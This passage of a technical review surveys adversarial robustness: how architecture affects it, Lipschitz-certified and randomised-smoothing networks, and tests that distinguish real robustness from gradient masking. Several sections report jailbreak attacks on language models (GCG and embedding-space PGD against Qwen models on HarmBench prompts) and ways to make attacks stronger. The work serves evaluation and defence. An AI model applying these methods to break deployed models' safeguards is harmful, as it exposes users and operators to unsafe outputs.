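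Networks that used more of the possible connections were more robust. A linear classifier trained to separate the 300 most robust designs from the 300 least robust reached 98.7% training accuracy. Nearly all of its weights were positive, so almost any added connection raised a design's score. In small networks, convolutions (the filters that do most of the computation) helped more on connections between neighbouring nodes than on longer skips.

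The best resulting network, RobNet-free, was 52.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD. With the same training, DenseNet-121 was 47.5% accurate and WideResNet-28-10 was 46.9% accurate. RobNet-free has 5.5 million weights, compared with 36.5 million for WideResNet-28-10. Guo and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, but Huang and colleagues later found that their own PGD-trained networks were 3.9 to 5.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack than under 20 steps of PGD. If RobNet-free behaved like them, most of its five-point lead over DenseNet-121 would remain. RobNet-free's lead over ResNet-50 was 7.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but only about 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

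### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels with small filters, while a standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch attend to every other. *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a 2025 study and the broadest recent comparison of the two families, ranked many combinations of pretrained network and training loss after adversarial fine-tuning. Among networks that already had adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, the convolutional ConvNeXt-T came first and third, and ResNet-50 came second and fourth. DeiT-S, a transformer in the same size class, came 22nd at best. A larger convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, came only 24th with one of the losses, so neither convolutional design nor size guaranteed a high rank.

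Giving different architectures the same training is hard, because good settings for one family may be poor for another. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, the robust ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) than the robust ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. All four had the same threat model, but a difference between ResNet-101 and the others could come from the architecture, the schedule or the augmentation.

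The ranking of architectures also depends on the dataset. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with TRADES and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the smallest VMamba did best, closely followed by Swin, and the standard vision transformer did worst. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, the standard transformer did better than the Mamba-based network. A transformer leads RobustBench on ImageNet and a convolutional network leads it on CIFAR-10, so there is little support for a general ranking of the families.

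### State-space models

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained small state-space models that read an image one pixel at a time. S4, DSS and S5 update their memory with fixed weights, Mamba's updates depend on the input, and Mega adds attention. The table shows each model's CIFAR-10 accuracy at its best checkpoint.

| Model | PGD training: 10-step PGD | PGD training: AutoAttack | TRADES: 10-step PGD | TRADES: AutoAttack |
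|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 36.19% | 30.90% | 36.00% | 30.55% |
| DSS | 37.31% | 31.65% | 37.44% | 32.55% |
| S5 | 31.49% | 28.89% | 31.34% | 26.56% |
| Mamba | 35.98% | 33.07% | 34.84% | 29.87% |
| Mega | 40.53% | 25.79% | 43.65% | 37.50% |

Adversarial training clearly works on these models, all of which scored below 1% under AutoAttack after ordinary training. Qi and colleagues conclude that attention helps state-space models benefit from it. Their results support this for TRADES, where Mega ranks first under both 10-step PGD and AutoAttack. After PGD training, however, Mega ranks first under 10-step PGD but last under AutoAttack. Its PGD accuracy also fell from 40.5% to 30.7% by the end of training, a sign of severe overfitting.

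After PGD training, all five models scored over 99% on MNIST's handwritten digits under 10-step PGD but below 1% under AutoAttack. They were also less accurate on unattacked digits than on PGD-attacked ones, scoring from 37% to 97%. They had apparently learned to recognise what PGD does to an image, which did not help against a different attack. TRADES, which also trains on the original images, raised AutoAttack accuracy to between 81% and 89% for the three models with fixed weights, but only to 53% for Mamba and 11% for Mega.

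The paper attributes some of the differences to how errors build up in the model's memory. Suppose a simple memory keeps 90% of its value at each step and adds an input of 1, so it settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If an attacker raises every input to 1.1, it settles at 11. If the larger inputs also make the model keep 95%, it settles at 22. With fixed weights, the error has a limit that depends on those weights, while input-dependent updates can let it grow much further. Attention can rescale the error, and a simpler scaling step gave a similar benefit without the overfitting.

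### Very large activations

Some robustness can also appear without adversarial training. In many trained networks, a few activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found these activations in simple residual networks, ResNet-18, vision transformers and language models. As the activations grew during training, accuracy under AutoAttack rose, often long after ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

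Their explanation concerns the points where ReLU units switch on or off. For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the distance from its input $x$ to the switching point is

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|}$$

With weights (1, 1), no bias and the input (0.3, −0.2), the input is 0.07 from the boundary where the unit switches. If the first value grows to 100, the distance is about 71, and no small change to the image will switch the unit. The network then behaves like a linear function over a larger region around each input. This would help gradient attacks, since the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation for the gain. But the argument doesn't limit how steep the linear function can be.

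To test for a causal link, the researchers set the largest activations to zero and measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack. In a small vision transformer, removing four of these activations cut consistency from 39.8% to 21.9%, while removing four random ones left it at 38.8%. In a small GPT-style language model, consistency fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Ordinary accuracy also fell sharply, from 63.5% to 26.0% in the language model, so some of the lost consistency may come from general damage to the network.

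The attacks were also mild. The perturbation limit for the ResNet-18 and vision transformers was 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twelfth of the usual CIFAR-10 limit. AutoAttack's gradient attacks ran for only ten steps with five restarts. For the language models, the attack changed token embeddings rather than text and left out Square, the only AutoAttack component that needs no gradients. The results therefore apply to small perturbations and provide little evidence about GCG or other attacks on the text itself.

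Residual connections contribute to this effect by carrying the large activations from layer to layer. When the researchers removed the connections, large activations still formed in the early layers but mostly did not reach the later ones. The design of the residual stream may therefore affect robustness, although nobody has tested this on multi-stream models.

### Does architecture matter in its own right?

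One view is that some designs are more robust than others regardless of how they are trained. The small but repeated gains from rearranging WideResNet's stages support this view, because they appeared with four training methods and carried over to VGG and DenseNet networks. The effect of large activations, which arises in ordinary training, also supports it. On this view, designers should look for structures that keep a network's output stable.

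Another view is that architecture mainly determines how well adversarial training works. The ordinarily trained networks that Malik and colleagues attacked all fell to near-zero accuracy, regardless of design. A component's value can also depend on the training method. Mega's attention, for example, helped under TRADES but not under PGD training. Capacity and smoothness help largely because adversarial training requires the network to fit harder examples and learn from a good attack.

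The second view fits more of the evidence. At the perturbation limits researchers normally use, no architecture in these studies has provided much robustness without adversarial training. With adversarial training, a poor architecture can lower robust accuracy by ten points, but rearranging the layers of a reasonable network has added only one or two points under AutoAttack, well below the gain from extra data. Multi-stream connections would probably need adversarial training to show a comparable gain, which would have to be measured against a single-stream network trained the same way.

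## Architectures with a guaranteed limit on sensitivity

The robust accuracies in the previous section are upper bounds, but some architectures also allow a proven lower bound. If the designer knows the maximum rate at which a network's scores can change with the input, a clear lead for one class proves that no adversarial input lies within a certain distance. The proof does not depend on how strong the attacks are or how useful the gradients are.

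In the earlier example of three small networks, network C's score changes by at most 1 per unit of input and starts 2 below the error threshold, so no input within a distance of 2 can cause an error. The same calculation gives a distance of 1 for network A, which is correct. Network B's output can jump by 2 after an arbitrarily small change in input, so the calculation gives no safe distance. The gradient attack failed on both B and C, but only C has a guarantee that covers the limit of 1.5.

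### The certified radius

A function $F$ has a Lipschitz bound $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\| \leq L\,\|x' - x\|$$

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $L$. Both distances here are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

For a classifier, $F(x)$ is the list of class scores. The margin $M$ is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. An input change of length $\delta$ moves the list of scores by at most $L\delta$. The worst case for the gap between two classes is when the leading score falls by $L\delta/\sqrt{2}$ and the other rises by the same amount, which closes the gap by $\sqrt{2}L\delta$. The predicted class cannot change while this is less than $M$, so it is safe within the certified radius

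$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With a margin of 0.5 and $L = 1$, the radius is 0.354. A common test radius for small images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is 36/255, or 0.141, so this prediction passes.

Suppose the network has 20 residual layers, and each layer's calculation has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1. Adding the input back raises each layer's bound to 1.1, and the bounds multiply to $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. With the same margin, the radius falls to about 0.053, which is too small to certify the prediction at 0.141. Scaling down the scores would not help, because the margin would shrink by the same factor.

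*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, illustrates the formula with a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A network with a constant of 1 had a much smaller margin but a certified radius of about 0.24.

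Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the test radius. The certified radius guarantees only that smaller perturbations will not change the prediction, so a confidently wrong answer can have a large radius. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network.

### Building layers with a constant of 1

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so designers try to give every layer a constant of 1. For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the constant is the spectral norm of $W$, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation divides $W$ by its spectral norm. For example, a layer that doubles one value and halves another has a spectral norm of 2. After normalisation, it leaves the first value unchanged and reduces the second to a quarter.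 Ten such layers would shrink the second value by a factor of about a million.

An orthogonal matrix avoids this problem because it only rotates or reflects its input, which preserves every length. A sequence of orthogonal layers also preserves every length, so the product bound is tight. With other layers, the bound can be loose. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two values and cuts the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 1, so the product bound is 1, but together they cut both values to a tenth. The certified radius is then a tenth of what it could be.

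Adding a penalty during training pushes weights towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Another method is to compute the weights from free parameters $\theta$ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$. For a two-by-two matrix, this formula gives a rotation by an angle that the network learns. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead changes the training algorithm so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, and corrects small numerical errors after every pass through the data.

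The other components need limits too. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with a step that shifts some channels by one position, and its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels. Neither can increase the distance between two inputs. For residual connections, designers can use a weighted average instead of a sum:

$$x_{l+1} = \frac{N-1}{N}\,x_l + \frac{1}{N}\,F_l(x_l)$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers. If each $F_l$ has a constant of 1, so does the whole network. With the ordinary sum, 20 such layers would have a bound of $2^{20}$, or about a million.

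Limiting $L$ is not enough on its own, because a network with $L = 1$ can still have margins close to zero. Designers therefore train these networks with a loss that penalises any margin too small for the target radius.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for a network with any architecture. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common class. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two most common classes, the certified radius is

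$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.32.

Averaging over the noise limits how quickly the vote can change, even if the network's output changes abruptly, whereas the noise in the random defences of 2018 only made an attacker's gradients unreliable. Brau and colleagues show that the limit on the vote is a Lipschitz bound of $1/\sigma$ on each transformed probability $\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

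However, the guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single run of the network. It holds only with a chosen confidence, often 99.9%, because the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. This can take 100,000 runs per image. Sampling also limits the certified radius, which is only about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 with $\sigma = 0.25$, even if all 100,000 runs agree.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

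The table gives results from Hu and colleagues for LipNeXt and for BRONet, a 2025 convolutional design with orthogonal layers. The training data for some versions also included images made by a generative model.

| Dataset | Network and weights | Generated images | Unattacked | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
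| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

LipNeXt outperforms BRONet by 0.6 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same size. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so extra data mattered more than the design, as it did with adversarial training.

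Networks trained for a larger certified radius are less accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with 2 billion weights trained for a radius of 36/255 classified 57.0% of unattacked images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2%. When the same design was trained for a radius of 1, the figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at that radius, but it had 51 million weights, so size may account for much of LipNeXt's gain.

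These radii are also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attacker who changes all of them equally can change each by only 0.65 grey levels out of 255 before reaching a distance of 36/255. Evaluations with PGD and AutoAttack usually allow changes of up to 8 grey levels in every value, a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. That is about 12 times the certified test radius, so these certified accuracies can't be compared directly with robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

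A certificate also depends on the software that computes it. Many programs estimate a spectral norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the true constant is 1.25 and the estimate stops at 1, the program will report a radius of 0.354 when the correct one is 0.283. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial inputs existed within that distance. Attacks are therefore still useful on certified networks, because a single success inside the certified radius proves that the certificate is wrong.

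### HyCAS

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, ICLR 2026) combines Lipschitz limits with randomness. Its design, HyCAS, replaces each convolution with a weighted average of three parallel branches. One branch removes fine detail, another uses spectrally normalised filters, and the third uses random filters. Each branch multiplies its output by a random mask with values between 0 and 1 and adds the result back, which gives the branch a stated Lipschitz limit of 2.

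HyCAS computes both a smoothing radius and a margin radius for each image and keeps the larger. The margin radius is $M/4$, slightly more conservative than the $M/(2\sqrt{2})$ that the general formula gives for $L = 2$.

| Dataset | Noise $\sigma$ | Unattacked | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 85.4% | 70.1% | 56.7% | 36.5% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 80.7% | 65.3% | 54.8% | 36.8% | 12.5% |
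| ImageNet | 0.25 | 72.3% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 40.7% | 5.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 69.2% | 60.6% | 53.9% | 41.1% | 24.8% |

These results are much higher than LipNeXt's, but there are reasons to doubt the larger radii. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and the 100,000 samples that Dhar and colleagues used, smoothing cannot certify a radius of 1.0, so those results must come from the margin. The proof for the margin radius requires masks that do not depend on the image, but according to the paper's appendix, the network computes them partly from the image's features. In that case, the limit of 2 does not follow.

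The limit of 2 applies to each block, so ten blocks in sequence would have a limit of 1,024. HyCAS compensates by scaling down the last layer, but this shrinks the margins by the same factor. With ten blocks, a certified radius of 1 would require a margin of about 2,000 before scaling.

The two papers also disagree about older designs. Dhar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 37.1% on ImageNet at a radius of 1 for LOT, an earlier network with orthogonal layers. Hu and colleagues report 22.4% for their own much larger network. Dhar and colleagues certified only every hundredth ImageNet test image, but a sample of that size would not usually produce such a gap by chance.

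The gains at smaller radii are easier to accept. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, adding the parts of HyCAS one by one raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75, which smoothing alone can certify, from 32.4% to 44.3%. HyCAS needs about 15 times as much computation per run. On ImageNet, a run takes 68 milliseconds, so 100,000 runs done one at a time would take almost two hours per image.

HyCAS also did well under ordinary attacks. On chest X-rays, it kept 86.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 8, compared with 74.2% for adversarial training. But the evaluators held the random filters and masks fixed while computing each attack, then drew new ones for the test, so accuracy could be lower against an attacker who averages gradients over many draws.

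### Why the mHC constraint gives no certificate

In mHC, Xie and colleagues constrain only the mixing matrices, but a certificate needs a limit on every part of the network, including the attention layers. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies token vectors by one another, so the effect of a small change grows without limit as the vectors get larger.

The mixing step alone does not have a guaranteed constant of 1 either, because the network computes the mixing weights from the input. Suppose two streams hold 10 and 0, and the mixing matrix gives each new stream half of both, so both become 5. If raising the first stream to 11 shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the new streams are 6.6 and 4.4. The input moved by 1 and the output by about 1.7, although both matrices are doubly stochastic. The limit on each matrix applies only while that matrix stays fixed, and an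 attacker's change to the input also changes the matrix.

Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* that small errors left by mHC's rescaling loop can build up over the layers. They replace the loop with a formula that keeps the matrix's spectral norm at 1. This should make training more stable, but the matrix still depends on the input and the layers' sensitivity still has no limit.

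A certified multi-stream network seems possible in principle if the designer fixes the mixing matrices, uses averaged residual connections, and limits every layer and its read and write weights. The guarantee would then come from those limits, and the number of streams would add nothing to it.

### Transformers with enforced limits

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained language models whose Lipschitz bound they controlled throughout training. They used averaged residual connections, capped the norms of the weights, scaled down the attention scores and removed the usual normalisation layers. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a known range, so they calculated the largest values that could reach each layer.

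The largest models had 145 million weights and trained on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% |
| Tightly limited | 10 | 21.2% |
| Loosely limited | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

The model with a bound of 10 lost almost half its accuracy. The loosely limited model matched the ordinary one but needed four times as much training text. Its bound is useless as a certificate, because a margin of 10 would give a radius of about $10^{-263}$. The bound is probably far above the model's actual sensitivity. The model's largest internal value on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

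Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to attack on two small image classifiers without attention, not on their transformers. Both classifiers were about 45% accurate on unattacked CIFAR-10 images, with sensitivity bounds of 15.2 and about 7,600. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attack's distance limit grew. This supports the link between sensitivity and robustness in small image networks, but provides little evidence about GCG on a language model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

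### Text changes in jumps

Even a language model with a small Lipschitz constant would be hard to certify, because swapping a single token changes its embedding by a large amount. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and those of unrelated tokens are at right angles. One swap then moves the input by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which is four times the radius of 0.354 in the earlier example. With $L = 1$, the model would need a margin of 2 to be certified against one swap and about 9 to be certified against 20. With $L = 10$, these margins would be ten times larger.

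*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead measures distance in edits. Its method limits how much each layer of a text classifier can respond to insertions, deletions and substitutions. As Brau and colleagues explain, a single run of the classifier can then certify that its prediction won't change within a certain number of edits.

*CluCERT* (2025) adapts randomised smoothing to attacks that substitute words. It repeatedly keeps a random set of words from a prompt and uses only those to rebuild the text. If the attacker changed none of the kept words, the rebuilt text is the same as it would have been without the attack. If a prompt has 50 words and each sample keeps 10, a sample excludes a single changed word 80% of the time and three changed words about 50% of the time. If an attacker changes 20 words, only 0.3% of samples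 exclude them all.

The certificate can therefore cover a few substituted words, but not an attack like GCG that rewrites a long stretch of text. The proof also assumes that whether a sample contains a changed word is roughly independent of the model's answer, so its guarantee is weaker than the guarantees for images. When an attacker writes the whole prompt, as is usually possible with a chatbot, there is no original text to count changes from.

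## Tests that separate robustness from a harder search

Certificates for language models cover only a few changed words, so evaluators have to judge most new architectures by attacking them. A single attack success rate can't distinguish robustness from masking, but robust and masked networks should respond differently when the evaluator changes the attack. The eight tests below are ordered roughly from least work to most. The evaluator runs each one with the same settings on the new network and on an unmodified network with matched training.

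| Test | Result if gradients are masked | Result if the network is more robust | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More steps and restarts | Success keeps rising or jumps about | Success levels off | A search that is stuck for good, for example on zero gradients |
| 2. No limit on the size of the change | Some inputs survive | Success reaches 100% | Masking that matters only for small changes |
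| 3. Gradient-free search | Matches or beats the gradient attack | Does worse than the gradient attack | Adversarial inputs too rare for random search |
| 4. Transfer from the unmodified network | Beats the direct attack | Does worse than the direct attack | Masking, if the two networks fail on different inputs |
| 5. Substitute in the backward pass | Success rises | Success stays the same or falls | A better substitute that nobody has tried |
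| 6. Attack on embeddings | Fails even without limits, or closes the gap between the networks | The new network withstands stronger attacks | Gradients that mislead this attack too |
| 7. Loss plots | The loss is jagged, or rises sharply and then falls | The loss rises slowly and smoothly | Trouble in directions that the plot leaves out |
| 8. Predicted against actual loss change | Predictions fail at the attack's step size | Predictions hold at that step size | Adversarial inputs many steps away |

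These tests can expose masking, but they can't prove its absence.

### More steps, more restarts and no size limit

The number of steps matters because an attack may stop while it is still improving. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, ran PGD on the embeddings of the language model Qwen2.5-3B. The attack succeeded on 31.0% of prompts with two steps, 59.9% with five and 72.1% with ten. Success was still rising at ten steps, so 72.1% probably understates the share of prompts this attack could break.

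Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, ran several of the tests on networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy under attack for four of them. Perturbations are limited to 8 except in the unlimited attacks. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published training methods.

| Training | Unattacked | One step | 25 PGD steps | PGD without a limit | Gradient-free search | AutoAttack |
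|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 8 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| One-step attack, limit 16 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The network trained on one-step attacks was more accurate on images attacked in one step than on unattacked images, but a 25-step attack broke it completely. More steps were not enough to reveal the weakness of the last two networks, whose accuracy was about 30 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

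Removing the limit on pixel changes tests whether the attack works. Without the limit, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, which no network can classify, so a working attack should bring accuracy to zero. Adversarial Interpolation kept 4.0% accuracy, a warning that the attack may not have worked properly. Feature Scatter passed the test by falling to 0.0%, although its accuracy at the ordinary limit was badly overestimated.

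Raising the perturbation limit in stages gives more information than removing it. When Gomes doubled the limit from 8 to 16, accuracy under PGD fell from 29.5% to 8.0% on the PGD-trained network but only from 67.5% to 61.5% on Feature Scatter. The attack on Feature Scatter was probably stuck, since doubling the limit lowered accuracy so little.

### Searching without the new network's gradients

Gomes's gradient-free search, SPSA, estimates slopes from the loss alone. It adds a small random change to the image, subtracts the same change from the original, and compares the two losses. If they are 1.3 and 1.1, the loss rises by 0.2 in the direction of the added change. Averaging 256 of these comparisons gives an approximate slope, even where the true gradient is zero or misleading.

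An attack with accurate gradients should beat SPSA, which only approximates them. On nine published defences, PGD left accuracy 2.5 to 12.5 points lower than SPSA did. On two others, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, PGD left accuracy half a point higher. That difference is too small to matter, because every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.5%, which suggests about 200 test images, so half a point is probably one image. PGD's lack of advantage on these two defences is the sign of gradient masking. SPSA did not find the adversarial inputs that AutoAttack found, so it could not show how much the two defences' robustness had been overestimated.

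In the transfer test, the evaluator computes the attack on the unmodified network and applies it to the new one. If it succeeds more often than a direct attack on the new network, the direct attack has missed some adversarial inputs. Weak transfer is much less informative. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The test used 500 images that the networks classified correctly and a perturbation limit of 4.

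| Images attacked on | Success on the standard network | Success on the robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 32.2% |

Direct PGD found adversarial versions of 161 images on the robust network, but PGD on the standard network found versions of only two that also fooled the robust network. Six attacks designed for transfer did little better, with success rates of at most 2.2% from standard to robust and 6.4% in the other direction. An evaluator who relied on transfer would therefore have judged the robust network almost invulnerable. The two networks have the same architecture, so a shared architecture does not guarantee transfer.

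A large perturbation limit causes the opposite error. At a limit of 16, PGD attacks generated on a standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard networks 6.2% of the time on average, while those generated on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled standard networks 78.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that large changes can damage an image enough to lower any network's accuracy, so high transfer at that limit does not necessarily mean that the networks share a weakness. They recommend a limit of 4 and, as a further check, attacks that must produce one particular wrong label.

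Transfer tests work best with a small perturbation limit and a source network trained the same way as the target. Even then, the result is strong evidence only if the transferred attack succeeds more often than the direct attack.

### Substitute gradients and continuous embeddings

The next test uses the backward pass substitution that Athalye and colleagues applied to the defences of 2018. For a four-stream network, the evaluator could compute the gradient as though all the streams were identical. Each layer then contributes

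$$I + w\rho J$$

where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, $w$ the average of its write weights and $\rho$ the sum of its read weights. Another option is to treat the routing weights as constants, which removes the terms for how they respond to the input. If either substitute raises the success rate, the true gradient was a poor guide. If the true gradient is a good one, a substitute should not help much, just as the Skip Gradient Method did not help a ten-step attack on the network whose gradients it used.

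A poor substitute for a defence's gradient can make a weak defence look strong. Diffusion purifiers add noise to an image and then remove it over many steps before a classifier sees it. Wang and colleagues list the usual attack as ineffective against these purifiers. That attack computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. They instead computed gradients through a similar purifier with only three denoising steps and averaged over its random noise. At a perturbation limit of 4, the resulting images fooled systems with other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. Those purifiers included simple filters and image compression as well as diffusion purifiers.

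For language models, the evaluator can also run PGD on the embeddings, which avoids GCG's search over tokens. On Qwen3-4B, Ciosek and colleagues' GCG attack succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench prompts, and ten steps of PGD on embeddings succeeded on 35.6%, although the two sets of prompts differed slightly.

An embedding attack without limits can't distinguish between models. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that such attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" of defence tested. The successful embeddings stayed very close to the originals in length and direction. If an unlimited attack fails, that suggests the attack is broken or the gradients are masked, but if it succeeds, that doesn't show the model is unusually weak.

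To vary the attack's strength, the researchers let the attacker change only some coordinates of each embedding. At 3.125% of Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 coordinates, the attacker controls 112 per token. They also set to zero every gradient entry below a chosen threshold. A fixed threshold would be a mistake when comparing architectures, because a design that made all gradients ten times smaller would push more entries below it and weaken the attack, even if the model's decisions stayed the same. Keeping a fixed share of the largest entries avoids this problem.

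Embedding attack results also do not show whether a working text prompt exists. Two models that are equally vulnerable to embedding attacks could still differ in how many text prompts break them.

### Loss plots and the size of each step

A loss plot shows how the loss changes as the input moves along a chosen direction. When Gomes moved images along their gradients, the loss rose quickly and stayed high on undefended networks, and rose much less on networks with real gains in robustness. On networks that masked their gradients, the loss rose sharply near the image and then fell steeply, so a one-step attack overshot the peak.

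A plot covers one or two directions out of thousands, and interpreting it takes some judgement. Researchers read the k-winners-take-all plots in opposing ways, for example.

The last test replaces that judgement with a number. For a small change $\delta$, the gradient predicts that the loss will change by

$$L(x + \delta) - L(x) \approx \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$$

The evaluator compares the change in score that the gradient predicts for a step $\delta$ with the actual change. The rippled network with the score $x + 0.1\sin(100x)$ shows why the size of $\delta$ matters. At $x = 0$ its derivative is 11. For a step of 0.001, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.0110, which matches the actual rise to four decimal places. For the attack's step of 0.25, it predicts a rise of 2.75, but the score rises by only 0.24. A tiny step therefore checks that the software computes the right derivative, including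 the contributions from every copy of the embedding in a multi-stream model, while a step as large as the attack's checks whether that derivative is useful to the attack.

The equivalent test for GCG compares the predicted and true losses of the swaps on its shortlist, though GCG can still succeed when they agree poorly. Ciosek and colleagues replaced true gradients with rough estimates, computed from the model's hidden state with a linear formula. On Qwen2.5-3B, this cut the ten-step embedding attack's success rate from 72.1% to 18.7%, while GCG's went from 49.4% to 50.9%. GCG tolerates rough gradients because it uses forward passes to choose the final swap.

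If the routing weights of a multi-stream model make GCG's estimates less accurate, the loss of accuracy might have to be large to matter. An evaluator can measure how much GCG depends on the gradient by replacing the gradient-chosen shortlist with random tokens and keeping the forward-pass check. If the attack's success rate barely falls, the gradient was contributing little on that model.

### A defence that passed the usual checklist

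Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients: one-step attacks beat multi-step attacks, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones, attacks with no limit on perturbation size fail on some inputs, random sampling finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack misses, and a larger perturbation limit does not raise the attack's success rate. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a network with none of the five signs as free of masking.

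*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how strong the noise should be. Its designers had reported none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with and without the method on 100 ImageNet classes. They then attacked the networks using PGD with ten steps and five restarts, first with ordinary gradients and then with gradients averaged over 25 random draws of the noise.

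| Perturbation limit | No noise, ordinary PGD | With noise, ordinary PGD | With noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add 5 to 10 points of robust accuracy. When the attack used averaged gradients, the noisy network did worse than the plain one. On DeiT-S, an image transformer, an apparent gain of 2.5 points at a perturbation limit of 2 likewise became a loss of 1.7 points.

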